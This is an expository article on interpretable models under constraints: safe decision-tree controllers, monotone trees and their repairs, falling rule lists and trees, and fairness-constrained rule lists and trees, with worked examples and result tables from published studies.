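Dropping actions is harmless only when the requirement is to avoid something. Suppose a robot has to reach a charging station, and in every state it may either wait or walk. Each action is acceptable on its own, since the robot can always walk later, but a robot following a tree that keeps only "wait" will never reach the station. Kinská and colleagues therefore keep only the best actions that have some chance of bringing the goal closer.

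### Tests taken from the physics of cars

The largest reduction came from using a different kind of test. Each test in the 2,713-node tree compares one quantity, such as the gap or the car's own speed, with a fixed number. Ashok and colleagues built a tree by hand with tests based on the equations of motion, and it had only 25 nodes.

The central test is whether an action would be safe in the worst case. Suppose both cars are travelling at 10 metres per second. The controlled car accelerates for one second while the front car brakes, and then brakes as well until both are reversing at full speed. This shrinks the gap by 42 metres. Since at least 5 metres must remain, accelerating is safe only if the initial gap is more than 47 metres. If the car coasts for that second instead, the gap shrinks by 20 metres, so coasting is safe above 25 metres. Below that, the car has to brake.

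The limits of 47 and 25 metres apply only to this pair of speeds. A tree that can only compare single quantities with fixed numbers has to approximate new limits for each combination of speeds, which takes up most of its nodes. With the physical test, the rule is the same everywhere: accelerate if that is safe in the worst case, otherwise coast if that is safe, otherwise brake.

In the 2021 version of the model, tests of this kind reduced the tree from 987 nodes to 11 without removing any safe actions, so the car could still follow as closely as before. By comparison, two rounds of safe pruning removed about half the nodes of the 2019 tree and increased the cost by 61 per cent. But tests of this kind are harder to understand, as with the bouncing ball's mechanical energy. In the 2019 version, the calculation behind the test has three conditions of its own.

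A tree this small can also expose mistakes in the model. While testing the first version of dtControl, Ashok and colleagues looked at a very small tree and noticed that the car braked when the car in front was far away. The tree was correct, but the model didn't describe the behaviour its designers had intended. The lookup table contained the same mistake, spread over some 300,000 lines.

Good tests are not always enough to keep a tree small. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026) describes a fruit-picking problem for which Storm, a program that computes optimal policies, produced a policy that needed a tree with 15 layers. The available tests did not suit the problem, and Storm had chosen arbitrarily between equally good actions in ways that no short tree could reproduce. Fixing only one of these causes would not have helped. The researchers added a test for which type of fruit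 had the most left, and also searched for a policy that suited a small tree. Within a minute they had a rule for picking whichever type has the most left. The 11-node cruise tree avoids arbitrary choices because it lists every safe action instead of choosing one.

### Looking for a policy that fits a small tree

If arbitrary choices make trees large, it makes sense to fix the tree's size first and then look for the best policy that fits. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a robot in a slippery maze. The fastest policy takes 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree of depth 4. The best policy that fits a tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps, about 4 per cent more. In some of the paper's experiments, an optimal policy fitted a tree of depth 2, while the optimal policy that Storm had computed did not fit one of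 depth 5.

Their tool starts with the set of all trees of a given depth and computes the best policy that combines actions from any of them. If that policy fits a single tree, the search ends. If not, the tool splits the set in two and repeats the process on each part, discarding any part that cannot beat the best tree found so far. This takes a lot of computing. The researchers report results for models with up to about 10,000 states, while the cruise controller has some 300,000.

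dtControl2+ε, the 2026 version of dtControl that produced the five-node tree for the hillside robot, handles larger models because it doesn't insist on the smallest tree. The user sets ε, the largest acceptable loss in performance. The tool computes the best possible result and leaves out states where even the worst choices would cost no more than ε. It then builds a tree from the rest and tries to merge neighbouring leaves. Unlike safe pruning, it may merge leaves that have no action in common. To keep the loss within bounds, it recalculates the performance of the whole tree after each merger and accepts only those that stay within ε.

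Kinská and colleagues tested the tool on 38 models and counted a tree as small enough to explain if it had at most 15 nodes. Fifteen models had such a tree with no loss allowed, 28 with a loss of up to a millionth, and 30 with a loss of up to 0.01. Allowing a loss of up to 0.01 reduced the tree to a single node on 18 models.

Many nodes in the older trees recorded choices that made no difference. In one model, several processes compete for a shared resource, and the aim is for the first process to reach a certain stage. The previous version of dtControl built a tree of 171,373 nodes because it recorded a decision for every state. The new version's solution is a single instruction to the first process, and everything else can happen in any order.

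In another model, two stations send messages over a shared cable and have to deliver them as quickly as possible. The previous version needed 125 nodes. With a permitted loss of 0.000001, the tree has five nodes, including a branch for what to do when two messages collide. With a permitted loss of 0.01, it has three nodes and no collision branch. Losing that branch causes only a small delay in this model, but in a car or a robot, a rarely used branch may prevent an accident.

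This differs from the 2019 method, in which safety stays fixed and only performance can get worse. In dtControl2+ε, the permitted loss applies to whatever the user chose to optimise. For the hillside robot that included avoiding obstacles, which is why the five-node tree was slightly less safe. A user who cannot accept this could set ε to zero for the safety requirement, or remove all unsafe actions from the model before building the tree. With the second option, the controller would need the list of safe actions as well as the tree while it runs, because it picks an available action at random when a leaf's action isn't available.

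## Monotone trees and falling rule lists

Monotonicity, the constraint from the dementia study, is a requirement about pairs of cases, whereas the cruise controller has to keep a car out of certain states. If one loan applicant is at least as good as another in every respect, a monotone model never gives that applicant a worse decision. Some ways of imposing monotonicity on a decision tree make the tree larger, and others make it smaller.

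To define it exactly, describe each case by *p* features, *x* = (*x*₁, …, *x*ₚ), coded so that a higher value should never lower the output. Write *x* ≤ *x′* when *x* is no higher than *x′* on any feature. A model *f* is monotone if, for all possible cases *x* and *x′*,

*x* ≤ *x′* implies *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x′*).

The monotonicity condition covers every possible case, including those missing from the training data. It does not directly constrain incomparable cases, meaning two cases that are each higher than the other on some feature. In practice, designers often constrain only some of the features.

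### A tree with one conflicting pair of leaves

Potharst and Feelders (2002), in *Classification Trees for Problems with Monotonicity Constraints*, give an example with three yes-or-no features, which could stand for a steady job, savings and a clean credit record. A lender refused one applicant who had none of these and another who had only a job. The lender approved an applicant who had only a clean record and one who had a job and savings. These decisions are consistent with monotonicity, and a tree with four leaves reproduces them all:

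- no job: approve if the record is clean, otherwise refuse
- job: approve if there are savings, otherwise refuse

The tree itself is not monotone. It approves a loan for a person whose only qualification is a clean record, but refuses the loan if the same person finds a job.

A computer can find such conflicts without trying every possible applicant. Each leaf covers a box in the space of features, with a lowest and a highest corner. Two leaves conflict if the lowest corner of the one with the higher label is no higher, on any feature, than the highest corner of the other. With features in the order job, savings, record, the leaf that approves people without a job has lowest corner (0, 0, 1), and the leaf that refuses people with a job has highest corner (1, 0, 1). These two leaves conflict, and no other pair does.

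A person reading the tree could easily miss this. The two leaves are in different branches, and each rule looks sensible on its own.

### Three repairs

To compare the repairs, suppose the lender has reviewed 100 applicants. It refused 40 who had none of the three advantages and 10 who had only a job. It approved 30 who had only a clean record and 20 who had a job and savings.

Pruning the savings test removes it and merges the two leaves below it into one leaf with 30 applicants, of whom the lender approved 20. The tree now approves anyone with a job or a clean record. It is monotone and has three leaves, but it is wrong about the ten applicants who have only a job.

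Relabelling keeps the tests and changes the predictions in the leaves. Al Sadawi and Feelders (2024), in *Monotone Oblique Decision Trees*, use isotonic regression, which adjusts the leaves' values as little as possible until no pair conflicts. It measures the adjustment by its squared size, weighted by the number of cases in each leaf. In the lender's tree, one of the conflicting leaves has 30 applicants and an approval rate of 1, and the other has ten applicants and a rate of 0. Both get the weighted average:

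(30 × 1 + 10 × 0) / 40 = 0.75

This is above one half, so both leaves of the savings test now approve, and the algorithm merges them. The result is the same three-leaf tree that pruning produced. Merging changes the average in the new leaf, so the algorithm checks for conflicts again and repeats the process if necessary.

The remaining repair adds an artificial example. The lender approved someone with a clean record and no job, so monotonicity implies that an applicant with both a clean record and a job should also be approved. Adding this applicant to the data means that the leaf that refuses people with a job contains both approvals and refusals, so the learner splits that leaf by credit record. The resulting tree is monotone and makes no errors, but it has five leaves.

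| Tree | Leaves | Errors in 100 | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 0 | no |
| Pruned | 3 | 10 | yes |
| Relabelled and merged | 3 | 10 | yes |
| Split after adding an example | 5 | 0 | yes |
| Grown again from the start | 3 | 0 | yes |

The last row is the tree that Potharst and Feelders obtain when they apply the constraint from the beginning. It approves anyone with savings or a clean record and does not test for a job. No tree with fewer than three leaves can reproduce all the decisions, with or without the constraint, so the constraint does not require a larger tree here. The five-leaf tree is larger because the repair kept the original first test, which was a poor choice.

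### Smaller trees from pruning

In *Pruning for Monotone Classification Trees* (2003), Feelders and Pardoel developed several ways to prune a tree until no two leaves violate monotonicity, and combined them with ordinary pruning. On artificial and real data, their monotone trees were considerably smaller than those a standard algorithm produced and predicted slightly better.

Pruning can only remove leaves from a given tree, so the smaller size is expected. The accuracy is more informative because it suggests that the branches that caused conflicts often fit noise. As in the dementia study, the standard learner had produced a larger tree than necessary.

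An experiment by Potharst and Feelders suggests the same thing, although it doesn't test a repair. They predicted whether the asking prices of 119 houses in the Dutch city of Den Bosch were above the median, using features such as volume, garden and number of bedrooms. They split the data at random 100 times, grew an ordinary tree each time, and then sorted the trees by whether they happened to be monotone.

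| | Monotone | Not monotone |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trees | 57 | 43 |
| Average number of leaves | 3.19 | 6.95 |
| Variance in number of leaves | 0.91 | 5.05 |
| Average error | 14.93% | 14.94% |

Potharst and Feelders conclude that monotone trees are easier to understand and more stable. But the difference in size may come partly from sorting the trees by whether they are monotone. A tree with three leaves has only three pairs of leaves that could conflict, while one with seven has 21. Small trees are therefore more likely to be monotone by chance, even if monotonicity doesn't make trees smaller.

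The conflicts were also minor. Potharst and Feelders estimated an upper limit on the chance that two randomly chosen houses would break the constraint. This limit averaged about 1.6 per cent for the non-monotone trees. So most of what a reader might have learned about prices from these trees already fit the constraint.

The experiment shows that a designer can sometimes get monotone trees without changing the learner, by growing many trees and keeping the monotone ones. The share that are monotone also gives a rough indication of whether the assumption of monotonicity suits the data.

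### Much larger trees from added examples

A learner can add artificial examples as it builds a tree. In the method Potharst and Feelders describe, it adds the lowest and highest corners of each box it considers. Each corner's label must be at least as high as that of any existing example below the corner, and no higher than that of any existing example above it.

Within these limits, the learner gives the lowest corner the highest possible label and the highest corner the lowest possible label. If the two labels are equal, monotonicity forces every case between the corners to have that label too, so the box becomes a leaf. If they differ, the learner splits the box and repeats the process. Moving the two labels closer together lets the learner stop sooner, which keeps the tree smaller.

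This works only if the data are monotone. Real data often contain inconsistent pairs, in which the case that is better on every feature has the worse outcome. In *Monotone Decision Trees and Noisy Data*, Bioch and Popova (2002) changed the method so that it relabels conflicting corners and always produces a monotone tree, but the tree can become very large. In one example with 15 cases and six features, changing one label created a single inconsistent pair. The data set grew to 288 points, and the resulting tree had 148 leaves.

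They then ran a larger test with 50 artificial cases, ten features and three classes, switching labels to add noise. They counted errors on 50 new cases. They also pruned the finished trees while preserving monotonicity. The pruned trees in the table come from the lowest error limit at which pruning had any effect.

| Inconsistent pairs | Nodes in full tree | Test errors | Nodes after pruning | Test errors after pruning |
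|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63 | 10 | | |
| 2 | 587 | 12 | 49 | 12 |
| 4 | 9,597 | 15 | 47 | 16 |
| 5 | 9,635 | 15 | 51 | 16 |

With four inconsistent pairs, 9,550 of the 9,597 nodes prevented one test error. The extra nodes come from trying to satisfy the monotonicity constraint while fitting nearly every training case, including the cases that contradict it. The constraint alone does not explain them, because the pruned trees also satisfy it.

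The same thing happened with real data on the bankruptcy risk of 39 firms, one pair of which was inconsistent. The tree had 11 nodes when Bioch and Popova removed one firm of that pair and 53 when they kept both. Pruning brought the larger tree back to 11 nodes. After they added noise until there were six inconsistent pairs, the full tree took too long to compute.

Pruning during construction avoids this problem because the learner never builds the full tree. In the artificial test with four inconsistent pairs, requiring at least five points in each leaf produced a 49-node tree that made 12 test errors, three fewer than the full tree.

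### Tests that combine several features

All these trees test one feature at a time. An oblique tree can test a weighted sum, such as whether twice a person's income plus their savings exceeds some amount. One such test may replace a series of single-feature tests, as the physical tests did in the cruise controller, but each takes more effort to read.

Al Sadawi and Feelders developed the first algorithm that guarantees monotonicity for a whole oblique tree. Conflicts are harder to detect in these trees because the leaves cover regions with slanted edges, which have no single lowest and highest corner. For each pair of leaves, the algorithm uses a theorem prover to check whether any two cases could violate the constraint. It then applies isotonic regression and merges leaves as before.

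An earlier approach only required the weights in each test to be zero or positive. This makes each test monotone, but not necessarily the whole tree. In the lender's original tree, too, a job, savings and a clean record each count in an applicant's favour in the test where they appear, but the tree as a whole is not monotone.

The restriction on weights is still useful to readers. Features that would otherwise have received a negative weight tend to get a weight of zero, which makes the tests shorter. The restriction also prevents tests that monotonicity would make useless. Suppose a test asks whether income minus savings is above zero. A higher income moves a person to one side, and higher savings move them to the other. Neither side can then have a lower prediction than the other, so both have the same prediction and the test has no effect.

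In experiments with 100 training cases on company bankruptcy, trees without either constraint were 81 per cent accurate. Requiring only the whole tree to be monotone lowered accuracy to 50 per cent, no better than guessing on these balanced data, because the repair came after the learning algorithm had chosen tests that conflicted with it. With both constraints, accuracy was 82 per cent.

The constraints helped most when data were scarce. With 50 training cases, using both constraints raised accuracy on the bankruptcy data from 72 to 77 per cent, but with 150 cases accuracy was 82 per cent either way. Al Sadawi and Feelders expect this, because a large sample will usually lead the learner to a true monotone relation without help. On one of six data sets with numerical outcomes, however, requiring the whole tree to be monotone more than doubled the squared error with 150 training cases. The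 paper gives no tree sizes, so it doesn't show whether the combined tests made the trees shorter overall.

### Why experts prefer monotone rules

Pazzani, Mani and Shankle, who ran the dementia study, published *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* in 2001. According to Al Sadawi and Feelders, it showed that medical experts found rules significantly more acceptable when the learner followed monotonicity constraints.

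Like the neurologists' ratings, this is evidence about whether experts accept such rules. It doesn't show that they apply the rules more accurately or notice other mistakes in them.

Monotone models may also be easier to explain because they limit which features can account for a difference between two decisions. Suppose a lender approves one applicant and refuses another, and the refused applicant asks why. In a monotone model, only features on which the approved applicant was better can account for the difference. Without the constraint, the explanation could be that the approved applicant had a worse credit record. Al Sadawi and Feelders make this point about explanations that compare two cases, and it applies however large the model is.

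### What the guarantee covers in other models

How much monotonicity helps a reader depends on what else the model contains. In an additive model with one curve per feature, no constrained curve may fall. A reader can check this on the graphs, and the constraint removes dips that would otherwise need an explanation. The check is harder if the model also has terms for pairs of features, because a pair term may fall as long as the feature's own curve rises enough to compensate.

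A lattice is a table of outputs for chosen combinations of feature values, with a formula that fills in the outputs between them. With two values for each of ten features, the table has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries. If the model must be monotonic in all ten features, a computer can check this by comparing the 5,120 pairs of neighbouring entries. A reader then knows the direction of each feature's effect, but still has to look up its size, which can differ across the table.

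Boosted models add up the outputs of many small trees. Auguste, Smirnov and Malory (2020), in *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees*, found that LightGBM, a popular program for building these models, restricted the trees more than monotonicity requires. If a test on a constrained feature gave 0.3 on the lower side and 0.6 on the upper side, LightGBM kept all later leaves on the lower side from going above the midpoint, 0.45, and all those on the upper side from going below it. In the paper's example, a group on the lower side with a true value of 0.7 received 0.45. A slower method that applied only the necessary limits gave the group its correct value and kept the model monotone.

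Auguste and colleagues also made the program less likely to test constrained features near the top of a tree, where each test restricts many later leaves. On census data about income, their best method reduced the model's loss, a measure of its error, by up to 1 per cent early in training and about 0.1 per cent at its best point. The change moved tests on age, education and working hours further down the trees. In a single tree meant for people to read, this would make the constrained features harder to find. It matters less in a boosted model, since hardly anyone reads the trees one by one.

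A method can also enforce the constraint after training. The package described in monorulerf's *Theory* trains an ordinary random forest, in which many trees vote, and then removes the leaves that break the constraint. The resulting forest is perfectly monotone in the chosen features, but it is less accurate than later methods by the same researchers, and no one can simulate it by hand.

A guarantee of monotonicity may explain little about how a model reaches its predictions, and this is clearest in neural networks. One way to make a network monotone is to require every weight to be zero or positive and to use units whose output never falls when their input rises. Raising a feature then cannot lower any layer's outputs, including the final score. In the network from the first section, this would restrict 4,700 of the 4,801 learned numbers, but a reader would still not know why a patient received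 a score of 0.6 rather than 0.4.

The constraint directly relates only comparable cases, which become rare as features are added. If *p* features are independent and continuous, the chance that two random cases are comparable is 2¹⁻ᵖ, which is 50 per cent for two features and about 0.2 per cent for ten. Real features usually rise and fall together, so the share can be much higher. In the house-price data, 2,217 of 7,021 pairs (about 32 per cent) were comparable.

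Al Sadawi and Feelders tested this with artificial data. They gave cases random labels that had no pattern except monotonicity, then changed a few labels to add noise. Trees trained on 50 cases with both constraints were 88 per cent accurate with two unrelated features, 64 per cent with six and 51 per cent with ten. With ten strongly correlated features, accuracy was 84 per cent. Knowing that a model is monotone therefore helps very little in predicting its output when it has many unrelated features.

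Readers also need to check whether a model described as "monotone" is guaranteed to be so. *Monotonic classification* (Cano, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2018) lists 35 entries for methods of this kind and marks fewer than half as always producing a completely monotone model. One of the others, an early tree learner, penalizes conflicts when it chooses a test, but a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh the penalty, so the finished tree may still contain conflicting leaves.

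### Falling rule lists

A falling rule list applies an ordering to the model's rules instead of its features. The predicted risk must never rise from one rule to the next. A list for intensive-care patients might look like this:

- if blood pressure is very low, the risk of death is 60 per cent
- otherwise, if the patient is over 80, it is 35 per cent
- otherwise, if the patient is on a ventilator, it is 20 per cent
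- otherwise, it is 5 per cent

Someone who wants to find every patient with a risk above 30 per cent can stop after two rules. In an ordinary rule list, a later rule might have a risk of 70 per cent, so the reader would have to check every rule. The constraint makes the most urgent cases quicker to find, even when it doesn't shorten the list.

A falling rule list can still violate monotonicity. In the imaginary pneumonia group from the first section, a list could begin with "over 65 and no asthma: high risk" and end with "everyone else: low risk". The risks fall and the list makes no errors on the data, but it still treats asthma as protective. To rule this out, a designer also needs a monotonicity constraint.

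Babbar, Boner and colleagues (2026), in *Falling Trees*, credit Wang and Rudin with introducing falling rule lists in 2015. Chen and Rudin published a faster learner in 2018. Neither learner guarantees the best list, and both depend on candidate rules that another program prepares in advance. Each run returns only one list, so a doctor who dislikes a rule has to wait for another run.

### Falling trees and the cost of branching

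Babbar and colleagues extend the constraint to trees. A leaf's risk is the share of its training cases with the outcome in question, such as death. When one branch of a test ends in a leaf and the other leads to more tests, that leaf's risk must be at least as high as the risk of every leaf on the other branch. A test with two leaves, or with more tests on both branches, adds no condition of its own.

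Branching can therefore exempt a tree from the constraint. In a complete tree of depth 3, every test leads to either two further tests or two leaves. No leaf sits beside a test, so the tree counts as falling whatever its risks are.

Babbar and colleagues therefore charge for branching. The branching cost H(*T*) of a tree *T* is the number of tests with further tests on both sides. It is zero for a rule list with one condition per rule, and 3 for the complete tree of depth 3. Their algorithm, GRAVITree, minimises

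share of training cases misclassified + μ × H(*T*)

among falling trees with a limited depth and a minimum number of cases in every leaf. If μ is 0.01, another branching test is worth adding only if it corrects more than 1 per cent of the training cases. If μ is 1, it costs as much as getting every case wrong, which leaves only rule lists.

Unlike the penalties in the first section, this one doesn't count leaves, so a list can grow without a larger penalty until it reaches the limit on depth or on cases per leaf. The user is choosing the tree's shape, and a tree with a low branching penalty isn't necessarily small.

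Branching also weakens the benefit for readers. Suppose a tree puts patients with very low blood pressure in a leaf with a risk of 60 per cent, then splits all other patients by whether they are ventilated. Ventilated patients end in leaves at 50 and 20 per cent, and the others in leaves at 30 and 5 per cent. This is a falling tree with a branching cost of 1, but someone looking for every risk above 25 per cent has to follow both branches.

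### How the constraint shortens the search

GRAVITree finds all falling trees whose score is within a small margin of the best, a collection known as a Rashomon set. Building every tree would take far too long, but the falling constraint lets GRAVITree discard many of them early.

Suppose the algorithm has already placed a leaf with a risk of 60 per cent, so no leaf further down may exceed that. It then considers a test that would send 50 patients to one side, 35 of whom died, giving an average risk of 70 per cent. No matter how the algorithm later divides these patients, at least one leaf must have a risk of 70 per cent or more, because an average cannot be higher than all of its parts. The algorithm can therefore reject the test immediately.

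GRAVITree also works on the side with the higher average risk first. If the best solution there is a single leaf, that leaf's risk becomes the limit for the other side. The algorithm then also keeps the best solution that has further tests, because it would remove the limit and might give a better tree overall.

The constraint makes one part of the search harder. Tree algorithms normally save the best solution for each group of cases and reuse it when another path leads to the same group. With the constraint, the limit on risk may differ between paths, so a solution saved on one path may not be allowed on another. GRAVITree stores solutions by approximate limit and checks each one against the exact limit before reusing it.

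### Decisions needed for high-risk cases

Babbar and colleagues measured the average number of tests a model applies to cases that actually had the outcome. They compared falling trees with falling rule lists, which they produced by setting μ to 1, and with TreeFARMS, which finds near-optimal ordinary trees and penalises the number of leaves. The figures below are averages of their reported results over the data sets.

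| Comparison | Data sets | Average error | Average tests per positive case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling trees | 22 | 23.3% | 2.87 |
| Ordinary trees | 22 | 22.6% | 3.16 |
| | | | |
| Falling trees | 21 | 23.3% | 2.95 |
| Falling rule lists | 21 | 28.6% | 2.00 |

Falling trees needed fewer tests than ordinary trees on 16 of the 22 data sets, but the average reduction was less than a third of a test. On the US National Institute of Justice's reoffending data, falling trees needed more tests (2.79 against 2.27). The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the falling constraint, because the two algorithms penalise different things.

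The reduction in tests sometimes came with more errors. On the mushroom data, falling trees needed 2.51 tests instead of 3.63, but they missed 3.4 per cent of positive cases, compared with 1.4 per cent for ordinary trees. On other data sets, they missed fewer positive cases than ordinary trees did.

Rule lists reduced the number of tests much more, needing fewer on 20 of 21 data sets, but they also made more errors on 18 of them. On the car-evaluation data, a list needed only 1.07 tests per positive case and missed none. Its overall error was 37.6 per cent, all of it false alarms, against 14.1 per cent for the falling tree.

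A low number of tests can mean that a model has learned very little. On an artificial problem called Monks2, falling rule lists missed 94 per cent of the positive cases. They averaged 0.47 tests per positive case, which is possible only if some of the lists contained no tests.

The researchers also built falling trees to predict deaths in intensive care, using hospital records of 3,148 patients who died and 27,090 who survived. They kept only as many survivors as deaths, so that a model could not do well by always predicting survival. They then chose the most accurate tree for each branching penalty.

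| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Falling rule list | 66% |
| Falling tree, one branching test | 69% |
| Falling tree, two branching tests | 71% |
| Falling tree, three branching tests | 69% |
| Boosted trees, same yes-or-no features | 73% |
| Boosted trees, original measurements | 78% |

The best falling tree was two percentage points less accurate than the boosted model with the same features. Turning measurements such as blood pressure into yes-or-no questions reduced the boosted model's accuracy by five points, a larger loss than from replacing the boosted model with a readable tree.

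Balancing the data by removing most of the survivors makes death look much more common than it was. A leaf with a risk of 60 per cent in the balanced data corresponds to about 15 per cent among all the patients in the original records. The percentages in the leaves are therefore far too high, but the order of the leaves stays the same, so doctors can still use the tree to decide which patients to see first.

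## Fairness constraints on rule lists and decision trees

Monotone models and falling trees restrict how predictions may differ between individual cases or leaves, whereas a fairness constraint usually compares groups. A lender might require, for example, that its model approve men and women at similar rates. Such a requirement constrains the model as the others do, though it is not a safety constraint in the narrow sense. Researchers have studied fairness constraints closely on small rule lists and trees, and some have published the resulting rules or their sizes.

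### Two definitions of fairness

Write *ŷ* = 1 when a model gives the favourable output, such as approving a loan, and *y* = 1 when the person would in fact repay. Statistical parity requires equal approval rates in both groups. Equal opportunity requires equal approval rates among those who would repay. In practice, designers set a limit on the gap:

- statistical parity gap = |P(*ŷ* = 1 | men) − P(*ŷ* = 1 | women)|
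- equal opportunity gap = |P(*ŷ* = 1 | *y* = 1, men) − P(*ŷ* = 1 | *y* = 1, women)|

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women would repay. A model approves 45 men, including 40 who would repay, and 27 women, including 24 who would repay. Its equal opportunity gap is zero, because it approves 80 per cent of the applicants in each group who would repay. Its statistical parity gap, the difference between the overall approval rates for men and women, is 18 percentage points.

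A perfect model would approve exactly the 50 men and 30 women who would repay. Its equal opportunity gap would be zero, but its parity gap would be 20 points. To reach statistical parity on these data, a model has to refuse some men who would repay or approve some women who would not.

A reader can tell from a tree alone whether it is monotone, but can't determine either fairness gap from the model alone, because both gaps depend on how many people in each group meet each condition. The same rule list could satisfy a parity limit in one city and violate it in another.

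### Searching for a fair rule list

Aïvodji, Ferry and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Fair Rule Lists*, present FairCORELS, which adds a fairness limit to an existing algorithm called CORELS. CORELS looks for the rule list with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The researchers set λ to 0.001, so another rule is worth adding only if it corrects more than one training case in a thousand.

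The search starts with an empty list and adds one rule at a time, using conditions prepared in an earlier step. For each partial list, the algorithm calculates the lowest score that any list beginning with it could reach. If that score is no better than the score of the best list found so far, the algorithm drops the partial list and all its extensions.

FairCORELS changes one step of the search so that a list can become the new best only if its fairness gap is within the limit. The algorithm still extends lists that exceed the limit, because later rules may bring the gap within it. Unlike the falling constraint in GRAVITree, which let the algorithm reject many trees early, the fairness constraint doesn't allow early rejection. It can also lengthen the search, because an accurate but unfair list is no longer a benchmark for dropping others. Aïvodji and colleagues stop the search when it has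 stored more than four million partial lists, so the published lists are not guaranteed to be the best possible.

### Shorter lists with stranger rules

One of their data sets, Adult, contains US census records from 1994. The task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and the groups are men and women. FairCORELS may not use gender in its rules. Without a fairness limit, it produced this list:

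- if capital gains are at least $5,119, income is high
- otherwise, if the person is single, it is low
- otherwise, if the person works in the private sector and has a bachelor's degree, it is high
- otherwise, if the person has a master's degree or doctorate, it is high
- otherwise, if capital losses are between $1,882 and $1,978, it is high
- otherwise, it is low

With a limit on the statistical parity gap, the list became shorter:

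- if capital gains are at least $5,119, income is high
- otherwise, if the person's occupation is not professional, it is low
- otherwise, if the person works more than 50 hours a week in the private sector, it is low
- otherwise, if the person is aged 36 to 61, it is high
- otherwise, it is low

The unconstrained list has five rules and a default, with an accuracy of 82.9 per cent and a parity gap of 9.1 points. The constrained list has four rules and a default, with an accuracy of 80.1 per cent and a gap of 1.9 points. The constrained list's shorter length doesn't conflict with the inequality in the first section, because that list also makes more errors.

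The constrained list is easier to read by any count of rules or conditions, but one of its rules is hard to justify as a statement about pay, even though anyone can apply it. For a 45-year-old professional in the private sector without large capital gains, the list predicts a high income at 45 hours of work a week and a low income at 55. A plausible explanation is that more men than women work such long hours, so the rule lowers the number of men with a high prediction. Because the list cannot include gender, the constraint can only work through features that differ between the groups, and a reader cannot tell from the list that this is why the rule is there.

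The same thing happened in COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants in Florida, where the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. Aïvodji and colleagues compared African-American and white defendants. One of their constraints limited departures from equalised odds, which requires both groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. The average of the two gaps fell from 21.7 to 4.8 points, and accuracy fell from 68.1 to 59.1 per cent. The constrained list predicts no further offence for anyone aged 26 to 45 without juvenile crimes, regardless of how many earlier offences they have. It therefore predicts that a 30-year-old in that group with ten earlier offences will not reoffend, but that a 50-year-old with two will. The unconstrained list makes the opposite prediction in both cases.

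These rules resemble the backward tests that neurologists disliked in the dementia study, although nobody has asked experts to rate these rules. A fairness limit can introduce backward tests and a monotonicity constraint removes them, so a designer who wants fairness without backward tests has to impose both constraints.

Aïvodji and colleagues publish a rule list for each of six definitions of fairness on each data set. Of the 12 constrained lists, five have one rule fewer than the unconstrained list for the same data, and seven have the same number. On COMPAS, four constrained lists have three rules instead of four but still contain six conditions, because each rule combines two. The other two COMPAS lists have seven conditions.

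Small differences between the published results mean little. On Adult, the list with a limit on the equal opportunity gap is the unconstrained list with its last three rules in a different order. All three predict a high income, so the two lists always give the same answer. Yet the paper reports accuracies of 82.9 and 82.3 per cent for them, and equal opportunity gaps of 1.3 and 0.8 points. The figures probably come from different parts of the data. The differences in the parity example are several times larger, but each comparison still uses only one pair of lists.

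On the Adult dataset, the best FairCORELS rule lists came close to LAFTR, a neural network trained to be fair. At an error rate of 21 per cent, LAFTR had a parity gap of 0.4 points, compared with 1.7 for FairCORELS. Later researchers could not reproduce the reported performance of FairCORELS with its public code.

### Rule sets that grow as the limit tightens

Lawless, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation*, use decision sets that predict "yes" if at least one rule applies. They measure complexity as the number of rules plus the total number of conditions, so a rule with three conditions adds four to the total.

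Their algorithm starts with a small collection of rules and repeatedly searches for a new one that would reduce the loss, rather than preparing every candidate in advance. It then selects the best combination of rules within limits on complexity and unfairness. The table gives the average complexity over ten splits of each data set, with standard deviations in brackets. The third data set, Default, is about clients who fail to repay credit.

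| Limit on the equal opportunity gap | Adult | COMPAS | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 50.5 (3.1) | 9.2 (0.8) | 9.3 (1.0) |
| 10 points | 60.1 (5.1) | 10.9 (0.5) | 9.3 (0.9) |
| 1 point | 59.9 (4.8) | 11.2 (1.8) | 11.4 (2.1) |

Complexity rose by about a fifth on every data set as the limit went from loosest to strictest. On COMPAS and Default, that is about two more conditions, or one more rule with a single condition, which a reader would hardly notice.

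The constraint can have caused the increase only if it ruled something out. Without a limit, the average gap on new data was 23.8 points on COMPAS, 7.6 on Adult and 1.3 on Default. A limit of 10 points should therefore matter on COMPAS but not on Default. Complexity did rise on COMPAS at that step, while on Default it rose only when the limit went down to 1 point. Adult doesn't fit this pattern. The complexity of its rule sets rose by almost ten when the limit went from 50 points to 10, although most of them should already have met the new limit, and did not rise when the limit became strict. Something else, perhaps the choice of complexity cap, probably explains most of the increase on Adult.

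When Lawless and colleagues trained two unconstrained rule sets on different splits of COMPAS, the sets performed almost equally well but had no rule in common. Differences between one constrained model and one unconstrained model may therefore be due to the split as much as to the constraint.

The two studies may have reached different results on length because they controlled it differently. FairCORELS counts every rule equally against a list. If the fairness limit leaves few rules that would correct enough cases to offset the added length, the list gets shorter and less accurate, as the pneumonia tree did at a penalty of 6. Lawless and colleagues tried several complexity caps at each fairness limit and kept the one that gave the best accuracy, so their learner could use extra rules to recover some of the accuracy lost to the limit. Their rules could also mention race or gender, which allows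 separate rules for different groups.

### Trees with a fixed size

A designer can also fix the model's size in advance, so that the constraint can lower accuracy but can't make the model larger. By the reasoning in the first section, the best constrained tree of that size makes at least as many training errors as the best unconstrained one.

*Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees* (Jo, Aghaei and colleagues, 2023) describes the tree, the path of every training case through it and the fairness limit in a single optimisation problem. A solver then looks for the most accurate tree that meets the limit. Other methods adjust a tree after training or penalise unfairness without setting a limit. The paper's trees have a depth of at most 3, so they have no more than 15 nodes, however strict the fairness limit is.

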